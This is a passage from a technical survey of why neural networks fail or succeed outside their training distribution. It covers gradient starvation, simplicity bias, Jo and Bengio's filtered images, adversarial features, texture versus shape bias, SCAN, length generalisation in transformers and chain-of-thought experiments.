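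An equivariant network has a symmetry built in, so its output changes in a prescribed way when its input is transformed, for example by rotation. If the output doesn't change at all, the network is invariant. A rotation-invariant network that has learned from data at some angles gives equally good answers at all others. In another experiment by Rocha and colleagues, the target depended only on the distance *r* from the origin, as 1/*r*². Networks that computed *r* exactly and learned how the target depends on it had an error of 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at new angles. At new distances their error was 4.88, about twice that of networks without the symmetry (2.42). The built-in symmetry covers only rotations. If the true function did vary with the angle, an invariant network could not learn it even inside the training range.

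### The exactness criterion

Rocha and colleagues propose one principle to explain these successes and failures. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes is "structurally equivalent to the underlying data-generating mechanism". A fitted approximation is accurate only where the data have calibrated it. They require that the architecture can represent the mechanism exactly and that the data determine which of the representable functions it is. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero can learn |*x*| and continue it indefinitely. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, it won't reproduce the other forty-seven.

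Their rule for systems with several parts is that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component it passes through, and of no others. The rule is useful because it correctly separates angles from distances in the 1/*r*² example, and because anyone can apply it by inspecting the architecture before running an experiment.

Their best example of exact extrapolation is a program that searches for formulas. Given points from sin(*x*² + *y*²) and a list of operations, it found the formula. An ensemble of six networks trained on the same points had average errors above 4 at larger distances. But the training points covered only about 0.6 of a period, so the formula's repetition came from the list of operations, as it did with SINDy. Without sine on the list, the program returned a wrong formula.

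They say that the criterion is not a theorem, and it seems too strong as a necessary condition. Suppose the true function is *y* = 2*x* and a network learns a slope of 1.999. Its error is 0.05% at every distance, which is good extrapolation by any ordinary standard. If they count this as exact because the form is right, then exactness requires only the right form and is compatible with some fitting. If they don't, hardly any trained network can meet the criterion, including the one that continues |*x*|.

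It is also unclear what the criterion implies for photographs or handwriting, where nobody can write down the mechanism. The network that recognised many printed digits after training on handwritten ones presumably had no exact rule for what makes a 3. Rocha and colleagues would reply that high accuracy is not the same as exactness. But then the criterion no longer identifies when networks generalise in the usual sense of succeeding on new inputs.

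One of their proposed refutations has the same problem. It requires a fitted approximation to agree exactly with a mechanism under shifts chosen by an adversary, but anything that did so would no longer count as an approximation. Another, which is easier to test, requires performance outside the training distribution to keep improving with more data or weights, on a mechanism the network cannot represent exactly.

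Their two conditions are not enough for success either. ReLU networks can represent the sum of the absolute values of their inputs exactly, but in the experiments of *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, they extrapolated this function correctly only when training settings such as the width and learning rate were suitable.

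## Why networks rely on surface cues

Networks also fail on images that look ordinary to people, often because they rely on a cue that predicted the label in training but no longer does. A surface regularity is a pattern that predicts the label in the data but is not what people mean by the label, such as a typical background colour or amount of fine detail. It is a shortcut if a network relies on it and it stops predicting the label when conditions change. A high-level feature is an internal variable that tracks a property, such as an object's shape, even when surface details change.

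*Gradient Starvation* (2020) discusses a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Either strategy would give zero training error and do equally well on pages held back from the same book, so only a game without arrows would show which one the network had learned.

Jo and Bengio (2017) argue in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* that photographs contain many surface cues. The training and test images in a standard dataset come from the same source, so they share backgrounds and other statistics. Earlier researchers had used simple image statistics to predict whether a scene contained a particular object. A network that learned only such statistics could therefore score well on held-out images without any concept of the object. This doesn't explain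 why the network would learn the statistics when the object itself also predicts the label.

### How an easy cue crowds out a harder one

Suppose a network has to tell apart two kinds of object, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each image has a colour *c* and a shape *s*, both coded as +1 or −1, and in every training image both equal *y*. The colour signal is three times as strong as the shape signal, so the network computes

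$$h=3w_1c+w_2s .$$

On a training image, the output times the label is *m* = 3*w*₁ + *w*₂, and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)). Gradient descent with very small steps then increases the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=\frac{3}{1+e^{m}},\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .$$

If both weights start at zero, *w*₁ is always three times *w*₂, so colour contributes nine times as much to *m* as shape does. When *m* reaches 5, the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, with 4.5 of the 5 coming from colour. If we then reverse the colours in the test images but not the shapes, *m* becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the probability of the correct label drops to 1.8%. Longer training lowers this probability further, because both contributions keep growing in the same 9:1 ratio.

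Colour also slows the learning of shape. Both rates are divided by 1 + *e*^*m*, so once colour has made *m* large, neither weight changes much. For a network trained on shape alone, the equations give *m* = 2.61 after the same amount of training, which corresponds to a probability of 93%. With colour present, shape contributes only 0.5 to *m*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

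*Gradient Starvation* proves that when two features of unequal strength overlap in the examples, making the stronger one even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers very wide networks whose kernel stays fixed during training. In an experiment with points in a plane, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the two classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training longer, adding standard regularisers and changing the optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

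In the worked example, shape is harder to learn only because its signal is weaker. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, instead measure difficulty by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Their simplest dataset has one easy input, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A harder input is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, so a classifier using it needs two thresholds. The rest of the *d* inputs are noise. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns to classify new examples almost perfectly, but with weights on the easy input roughly √*d* times as large as those on the harder one. The theorem covers networks with many more hidden units than inputs, so extra width does not prevent the imbalance.

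The symmetry of the harder input helps explain this. Its values of −1 and +1 cancel when averaged over a class, so at the start of training it has almost no overall correlation with the label, and the weights on it hardly move. The weights on the easy input get a consistent gradient from the first step, which brings the loss close to zero before the network could begin to combine units to use the harder input.

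Shah and colleagues found the same preference with real images. They placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the photographs with random ones left their outputs essentially unchanged, while replacing the digits with random ones reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

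### When the easy cue is sometimes wrong

Training examples that contradict the easy cue might help. In the worked example, an image with the wrong colour has a negative *m*, and its gradient is large once the other images' gradients have faded. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, tested this with small black-and-white images from three classes, which contained two cues to the class. One cue was where the dots tended to lie, and the other was a combination of three symbols, each a plus or a cross. A network needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the dots alone and 849 to learn the symbols alone.

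When both cues were always right, a network with 100 hidden units scored 96.2% on images with only dots and 33.3% on images with only symbols, no better than guessing among three classes. When the dots were wrong in 23% of the training images, it scored 85.0% on symbols alone and 77.4% on dots alone. So the network could learn to use the symbols, the harder cue, but did so only when the dots were sometimes wrong.

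An easy cue that is occasionally wrong may still keep a network from learning harder, more reliable ones. Shah and colleagues trained networks on an easy input that was right 95% of the time, alongside harder inputs that were always right. The networks scored about 95% on new data and did not use the harder inputs, even after a wide search over training settings. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, higher than the easy input alone allows, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions. In this experiment, the preference for an easy cue lowered accuracy even on new data from the training distribution.

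*Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which keeps an easy cue from driving the loss to zero on its own. On Colored MNIST, a network trained without the penalty had 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in testing, where the colours were reversed. With the penalty, test accuracy was 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network given only grey digits. The penalised network had still learned the colours, since it scored just 9.4% on reversed colours without digits, but its predictions from colour were less confident and shape could change them. The researchers chose the settings using the test data, so the result shows that information about shape was available to learn, but not that the method would work if the settings were chosen without that data.

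It is also unclear whether a network trained on Colored MNIST makes a mistake by relying on colour. A quarter of the dataset's labels are flipped at random, so shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the training set. Relying on colour therefore produces fewer errors on the training data than relying on shape.

A preference for easy cues can also be useful. If the strongest cue still predicts the label in new data, ignoring weaker ones protects the network from overfitting, and earlier examples showed that a preference for simple functions can help a network extrapolate. The evidence for an extreme preference also comes mostly from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, which leads researchers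 to build datasets where the features are obvious. Ordinary photographs contain too many partly reliable cues to list.

### Jo and Bengio's filtered photographs

Jo and Bengio looked for surface cues in ordinary datasets by changing the statistics of images while keeping the objects recognisable. They used two datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the second of which contains photographs of house numbers. A Fourier transform rewrites such an image as a sum of 1,024 wave patterns for each colour channel. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies to fine detail. In natural images, power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so most of the content lies in the low and middle frequencies, and a filter can remove many of the high ones without hiding the object.

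Jo and Bengio made two filtered versions of each dataset. The low-frequency version kept only the frequencies within a fixed distance of zero, 377 of the 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and 61 for SVHN. The randomly filtered version deleted each frequency with a probability of 10%. They drew the random pattern once and applied it to every image, so the filter left the same kind of trace throughout the dataset. Judging by the sample images, both filters produce visible artefacts and some odd colours, but people can still recognise the objects. Jo and Bengio did not measure how accurately people recognised them.

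They then trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on each version and tested them on all three. The error rates below are for the 200-layer networks, and each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error in its row.

| Training images | Error on originals | Error on low-frequency | Error on randomly filtered | Gap, 200 layers | Gap, 92 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 | 20.21 |
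| CIFAR-10, low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 | 11.54 |
| CIFAR-10, randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% | 28.29 | 28.27 |
| CIFAR-10, all three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| SVHN, original | 1.88% | 8.31% | 2.42% | 6.43 | 6.46 |
| SVHN, low-frequency | 3.56% | 4.90% | 4.77% | 1.34 | 2.17 |
| SVHN, randomly filtered | 2.95% | 9.85% | 1.96% | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| SVHN, all three | 1.94% | 4.87% | 2.06% | 2.93 | 2.95 |

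The largest gap, 28 percentage points, was for networks trained on randomly filtered images and tested on low-frequency ones. Networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs had a gap of 18 to 20 points. More than doubling the depth hardly changed any of the gaps, so a lack of layers doesn't explain the smaller networks' failures.

The size of the gap also depends on which images the network was trained on. A network trained on low-frequency photographs had an error rate of 6.35% on the originals, while one trained on the originals had an error rate of 23.37% on the low-frequency versions. The low frequencies therefore contain enough information to classify about 93% of the images correctly. The network trained on the originals learned to depend partly on fine detail, although it could have classified the images nearly as well without it.

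Jo and Bengio conclude that the networks learn surface regularities and not high-level abstractions. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far, because the network trained on the originals still classified more than 76% of the low-frequency photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. Those photographs had lost nearly two thirds of their frequencies. The network could have learned something about shape as well as fine detail.

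### Whether training on every version teaches the concept

Training on all three versions together reduced the CIFAR-10 gap to about 2 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the original photographs. Jo and Bengio deny that such a network has learned the concepts. They think it has more likely become superficially robust to these particular changes, and that another kind of filter might open a new gap. They compare this to adversarial training, where training a network on images altered to fool it makes it more resistant to similar alterations but not to all alterations.

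Their caution is reasonable. The test images were filtered in the same ways as the training images, so low error again measures only performance on new images of familiar kinds. A network could achieve it by learning a separate set of cues for each version of the images.

But neither the claim nor its denial has been tested. If a gap is evidence that a network relies on surface statistics, the disappearance of the gap should be at least weak evidence against that. Otherwise, no result of this experiment could show that a network had learned a concept. A fairer test would train a network on several filters and measure its accuracy on one left out of training. Jo and Bengio also admit that people see objects under an enormous range of lighting and viewpoints, which makes it unfair to compare a network trained on one dataset with a person. If varied experience helps people form concepts, it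 is odd to dismiss in advance the possibility that it helps networks do the same.

### Fragile features that really predict the label

Jo and Bengio base part of their case on adversarial examples, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a network misclassify an image with high confidence. They take this as a sign that the network has no concept of the object. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network is instead responding to real patterns that people don't see.

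They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A feature can easily meet the first condition and fail the second. Take images of 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, where every pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than 0.5 in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single pixel is a poor guide to the class, but the average of all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so it identifies the class almost without error. An adversary can reverse the answer by shifting each pixel by 0.02 towards the other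 class, which is hard to notice because the shift is only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image very slightly so that an ordinary network put it in another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal photographs with normal labels.

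With randomly chosen new classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on normal photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible objects would misclassify normal photographs. The network still reached 43.7%. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify normal photographs.

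On this account, relying on fragile features is consistent with the training objective, which rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, whether that is an animal's ears or tail or a pattern that people can't see. Adversarial examples are therefore weaker evidence of a failure to learn, since the network has learned something true about its training data. But the objective gives no reason to expect these features to predict the label in a different distribution.

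Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have other causes, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report many such examples in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They reason that a feature of the data should affect every network trained on it, whereas a blind spot in one network should not affect copies trained from different random starting weights. A sizeable share of the successful attacks that used very small alterations fooled only the network they were designed for, while most attacks with larger alterations used features that the copies shared.

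They also built attacks designed not to transfer to the copies. Applying the flips, crops and other small changes used during training returned 85.7% of these altered images to their original class, while images from ordinary attacks kept their false class 95.1% of the time. So some adversarial examples look like plain defects, and predictive features explain only part of the phenomenon.

Fragile features can also be related to the objects. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some respond to small patterns linked to visible, meaningful ones, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. A network that uses the first kind may be detecting part of what makes a cat look like a cat, at a scale people don't notice.

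### Texture bias and its revision

For several years, the best-known claim about surface cues was that image networks recognise texture and people recognise shape. It comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, who studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image networks of the time. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and four networks to name what they saw. They then counted how often the answer matched the shape:

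$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}} .$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. The formula leaves out answers that matched neither cue, which were common for both people and networks.

The architecture did not force the network to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network under nearly every distortion they tried, apart from blurring.

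They also showed that a network needs little information about shape to score well on ImageNet. A network modified to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together, included the right class in its top five predictions for 70.0% of photographs. The same design did so for 10.0% of the repainted images.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion about texture. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. Human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows examples where parts of an object's outline leak into the supposed texture.

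Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. They then showed the altered photographs to twenty people and a range of networks. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals. ViT and DeiT are transformers of the same size, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

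| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling small pieces of an image hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than smoothing the image's texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, meaning parts of objects and short stretches of outline, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance.

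The comparison between shape and texture is uneven. By the study's own measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The network's performance may have dropped less with smoothing partly because smoothing removed less information. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. Comparisons within each column are safer because the people and networks saw the same images. In those comparisons, the basic ResNet-50 did much worse than people both without fine texture and without local shape.

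The two studies disagree more about what to call the cue than about how the networks behave. Geirhos and colleagues count many small bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Both studies find that an older network with basic training depends on small local patterns much more than people do. The claim that this is a fixed property of convolutional networks has not held up, and Geirhos and colleagues' own repainted images were already evidence against it.

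### A failure in medical imaging

The most important cue depends on the data. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on five medical datasets, and removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on all except a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy more on satellite and aerial images than on everyday photographs or medical images. Calling these cues "surface" can be misleading, because colour is sometimes a real sign of disease, and texture may be the best way to identify a field of crops.

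Colour becomes a shortcut when it also depends on who made the image. Aguilar and colleagues' tumour detector, described earlier, did much worse at a hospital that stained its tissue differently, and most of the drop in performance disappeared once all the images had a common stain. Held-out images from the training hospitals cannot reveal this kind of problem, because they have the same stains as the training images.

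### Vision-language models

Of the models Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP came closest to people overall. They suggest that learning from text directs a model towards the meaning of an image and away from its surface. But CLIP also trained on far more images than the other models, so the text may not explain the result. DeiT, which trained without text, kept 73.0% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle, close to CLIP's 75.8%.

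This result also does not rule out shortcuts in CLIP, because the experiment removed cues but never made them point to the wrong answer. A model that can use either shape or texture will do well when one of them is missing, but may still follow texture when the two conflict. CLIP dates from 2021, and Burgert and colleagues did not test newer vision-language models that answer questions about images in free text. Testing whether those models still depend on shortcuts would require images in which a familiar cue contradicts the correct answer.

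## New combinations, longer inputs and rules

A network can also fail when every cue still means what it did in training, because familiar parts appear in a new combination or because the input is longer than any training example. Handling new combinations correctly is called compositional generalisation, and handling longer inputs correctly is called length generalisation. Someone who knows the rule for addition can add any numbers, however long, so these tests are directly relevant to whether networks learn rules.

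A network that has seen every part in training may still fail on new combinations of those parts. Suppose a number *y* depends on two parts, each with ten possible values, which makes 100 combinations. One model stores a number for each value of each part and predicts *y* by adding the two relevant numbers. Nineteen suitable examples determine its predictions for all 100 combinations. A second model stores a separate number for every combination, so it can fit the same 19 examples exactly, but they don't determine its predictions for the other 81. Which solution a network learns depends on its inductive bias, and the additive one is right only if the parts combine by addition.

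### Marcus's identity-function argument

Gary Marcus's network, described earlier, learned to copy even numbers but not odd ones. A very simple network for copying binary numbers shows how this can happen. Let it have one output for each digit,

$$o_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j\Big),$$

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With cross-entropy loss, each example changes the weight *w*ⱼᵢ in proportion to (*x*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ)*x*ᵢ. Every even number ends in 0, so the weights from the last input digit never change. The correct last output is always 0, so training makes its bias more and more negative. Given 7, or 0111, the network then outputs 0110, which is 6. More even numbers only strengthen the habit. Nor does a hidden layer remove the problem, since the weights into the last output still learn only to produce 0.

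Marcus's general argument, as Rocha and colleagues summarise it, is that a network with separate free parameters for each item cannot extend a rule about all items to an item outside the training set. The argument depends on those parameters being separate. If the network computes every output as σ(*wx*ⱼ + *b*), with the same *w* and *b* for all digits, it can learn to copy from the digits that vary in training and then correctly copy the last digit, which does not. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position, but it learns a separate vector for each token, so the vector for a token that never occurs in training remains essentially arbitrary.

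Rocha and colleagues mention two constructive replies to Marcus's argument. Smolensky showed that a network can in principle attach a value to a variable using tensor products, and Webb and colleagues built a network that applies what it has learned to new entities. The argument therefore rules out certain designs, and people can avoid the problem by choosing another. It leaves open whether a network could acquire the same ability from training.

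### SCAN and the reply from many small grammars

Lake and Baroni (2018) tested this with language in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their dataset, SCAN, contains commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to translate into a sequence of actions, here JUMP JUMP. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, recurrent networks translated nearly all the test commands correctly. In another test, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, while other verbs also appeared in phrases such as "walk twice". The networks failed on almost every command that combined "jump" with other words. They also did poorly on commands that required longer action sequences than those in training.

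The networks must have learned something about "twice", since they could handle it with other verbs. But the training data for a network trained only on SCAN contains just a handful of verbs, and one of them, "jump", never occurs in a phrase. Nothing in the data requires the network to treat "jump" like the others. People who take the test have already learned thousands of verbs that behave alike, so the failure might be due to the training data as much as to the network.

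Lake and Baroni's later work supports this explanation. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a transformer on many small grammars in which made-up words stood for symbols or for operations on symbols. For each grammar, the network received a few examples and had to interpret new phrases. The words' meanings changed between grammars, so memorising them did not help. After this training, the network interpreted new phrases about as accurately as people did. A network trained with a similar procedure on SCAN solved the "jump" test almost perfectly but still failed on longer outputs.

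The network could use a newly learned word in phrases it had never seen, which answers the original complaint that networks could not do this. It acquired the necessary inductive bias from its training, with no special mechanism for variables. In a sense it was only interpolating between grammars, because each new grammar came from the same generator as the old ones. The result also does not show that ordinary language data produce the same bias, because Lake and Baroni designed the grammars to reward it.

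### Why longer sums are difficult

The remaining failure, on longer outputs, also affects arithmetic. To add two numbers, a transformer has to match digits with the same place value. In 314+159, the two hundreds digits are four places apart. Matching digits are six places apart when both numbers have five digits, and 21 when both have twenty. A network trained only on five-digit numbers could learn to look six places back, which causes no errors in training but fails on longer sums. Carrying adds a second difficulty, because in 9,999+1 the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the inputs.

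Transformers often represent position by adding a learned vector to each token according to its place in the input, but the vectors for places beyond the longest training example receive no training. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, avoid this by starting each training input at a random place in a longer window. This trains all the position vectors, but some pairs of distant positions never occur in the same input, and the network may attend from one to the other by accident.

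Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner picks a transformer with nearly the lowest complexity among those that match the target function on all inputs up to length *n*/2. The complexity measure counts layers, attention heads and numerical precision, and penalises large weights and attention between distant positions. The theorem states that the learner succeeds on all inputs up to length *n* once *n* is large enough, with bounded complexity, exactly when the function can be computed at every length by an idealised transformer that uses position only locally or periodically. Finding the previous token is a local use, and distinguishing odd places from even ones is a periodic use.

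The proof relies on bounded complexity leaving only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain. This is consistent with Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues, which concerns a fixed training window, because here the window keeps growing and the learner is already biased towards simple algorithms.

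Huang and colleagues worked out which tasks fall inside this guarantee:

| Task | Inside the guarantee? | Use of position |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two symbols is more common | Yes | None |
| Check that one kind of bracket is balanced | Yes | None |
| Copy a string in which no symbol repeats | Yes | Local |
| Decide whether a row of identical symbols has even length | Yes | Periodic |
| Decide whether a string contains an even number of *a*'s | No | |
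| Copy any string | No | |
| Add two *n*-digit numbers | No | |

Addition is excluded because too little information can pass from one half of the input to the other. In the restricted transformer, everything the second half needs from a first half of length *N* fits into *C* log *N* bits, where *C* does not depend on *N*. If the two halves are the two numbers, computing their sum requires every digit of the first number. Those digits take about 3.3*N* bits, which is more than *C* log *N* when the numbers are long enough.

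They then trained ordinary transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. Successes and failures matched the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages that the theory covers and failed on the other four. The researchers had chosen the training settings by looking at lengths up to 100, which are all shorter than these test inputs. These experiments refute the claim that transformers can never handle longer inputs than they were trained on.

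The theory does not estimate how long the training inputs have to be, or prove that a transformer trained on a task outside the guarantee will fail at twice the training length. It also does not cover other ways of representing position, such as position coupling, which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2024. In position coupling, digits with the same place value share a position label, so the distance between them no longer matters. This helps transformers add longer numbers, but someone who knows how addition works has to assign the labels.

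### Architecture and the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks sets of strings by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need a fixed amount, some others need a stack, and others need a tape the machine can read and rewrite. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on tasks from these classes and tested them on longer strings. Recurrent networks could solve tasks up to the regular level, those with an added stack did better, and those with an added tape did better still. The results did not fit the hierarchy perfectly, since the networks with a tape failed on binary multiplication and square roots. Where models failed, extra data and training time never led to "any non-trivial generalization" (quoted by Rocha and colleagues), even though the models had enough capacity.

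Transformers did not fit the hierarchy and failed on regular tasks. Huang and colleagues' results help to explain this, because the hierarchy does not rank tasks by how hard they are for a transformer. A recurrent network can decide whether a string has an even number of *a*'s by storing a single bit and flipping it each time it reads an *a*. A transformer reads all the symbols at once and combines them by weighted averages. Replacing one *a* with a different symbol in a string of *N* symbols changes a plain average by only about 1/*N*, but it has to reverse the answer. A transformer can check that a string consists of equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s in that order, even though this task is higher in the hierarchy, because it depends mostly on comparing counts.

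These networks were small and learned one task at a time. The finding that architecture matters probably applies to larger transformers too, at least when they answer in a single pass. But a language model that writes out intermediate steps can reread them, which gives it something like a tape, so the failures do not carry over directly to such models.

### Extending the range by further training

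Two studies from 2025 found ways to make transformers work on longer inputs without new position labels. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee and colleagues had a transformer solve problems slightly longer than its training examples, discarded answers that looked unreliable, and trained it on the rest. Signs of an unreliable answer included unusual shortness and disagreement between several models. Repeating this process extended the transformer's addition from 10 digits to 100.

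The process depends on extrapolation because the model itself produced the first solutions to longer problems, even though 99-digit sums are within the training distribution by the last round. If the model had always failed just outside the range of its examples, there would have been no correct answers to keep. Each round needs only a little extrapolation, plus a filter that removes most of the mistakes before the model trains on them.

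In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), Cai and colleagues trained a transformer on short examples of one task and long examples of a related one. The model could then handle longer inputs on the first task too. They found this with arithmetic, string operations and mazes, and saw similar effects in pretrained language models. The transfer tended to occur when the two tasks used the same attention heads. If this happens widely, anyone who looks only at the training examples for one task will underestimate how far a broadly trained model can extrapolate on it.

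### Chain of thought with two operations

Language models do better on many reasoning tasks when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that these steps imitate patterns in the training data and become unreliable when problems differ from that data. To control what the models had seen, the researchers trained models from scratch on strings of letters with two operations. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem gave a string and two instructions, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the final answer.

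| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct intermediate steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first test, the model had seen both operations in both positions, so it failed to combine parts it had already seen. Zhao and colleagues trace its few correct answers to strings such as ANAN, for which both operations give NANA. Exactly 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. That is the score one would expect from a model that always rotates on the second step. Every training problem that began with a shift had continued with a rotation, so the model could predict the second operation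 without using the second instruction. It needed that instruction only in problems that began with a rotation, and the correct answers suggest that it did not learn to use it after a shift.

The last two tests are weaker evidence. The model saw only one pair of instructions in training, so it didn't need to learn that instructions matter. It followed the familiar order and still got every answer right, because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues also report scores of 0% when the test included an operation that never appeared in training. No learner could have done better, because training gave no information about what the new instruction meant.

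The tests of length have a similar weakness. A model trained only on four-letter strings gave no exactly correct answers for strings of two, three, five or six letters, and its answers tended to be four letters long. But the rules "answer with four letters" and "answer with as many letters as the input" both fit the training data. When the researchers packed the training strings in a way that varied their length, performance on new lengths improved.

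One error suggests that the models learned more than complete answers. A model trained on strings from the first half of the alphabet had to shift and then rotate NNNQ. It wrote AACE as its intermediate step, which is wrong, and then answered NNPR, which is the correct rotation of AACE. This is a single example, but it fits a model that has learned an operation and cannot yet apply it to unfamiliar inputs.

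Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a bound on the average test loss. If no single loss exceeds *B*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\mathrm{test}}\le \hat R_{\mathrm{train}}+2B\,\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{train}},\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{test}})+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Once TV reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least *B*, so any model satisfies the bound, even one that fails on every input. The bound can explain why success is likely when the distributions are similar, but it does not predict failure when they differ.

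The results changed little between models with 62,000 weights and models with 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues infer that size makes no difference to the kind of failure. But all these models were trained on the same narrow data, and extra weights do not supply the missing information about what an instruction means. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about larger models that are also trained on broader data.

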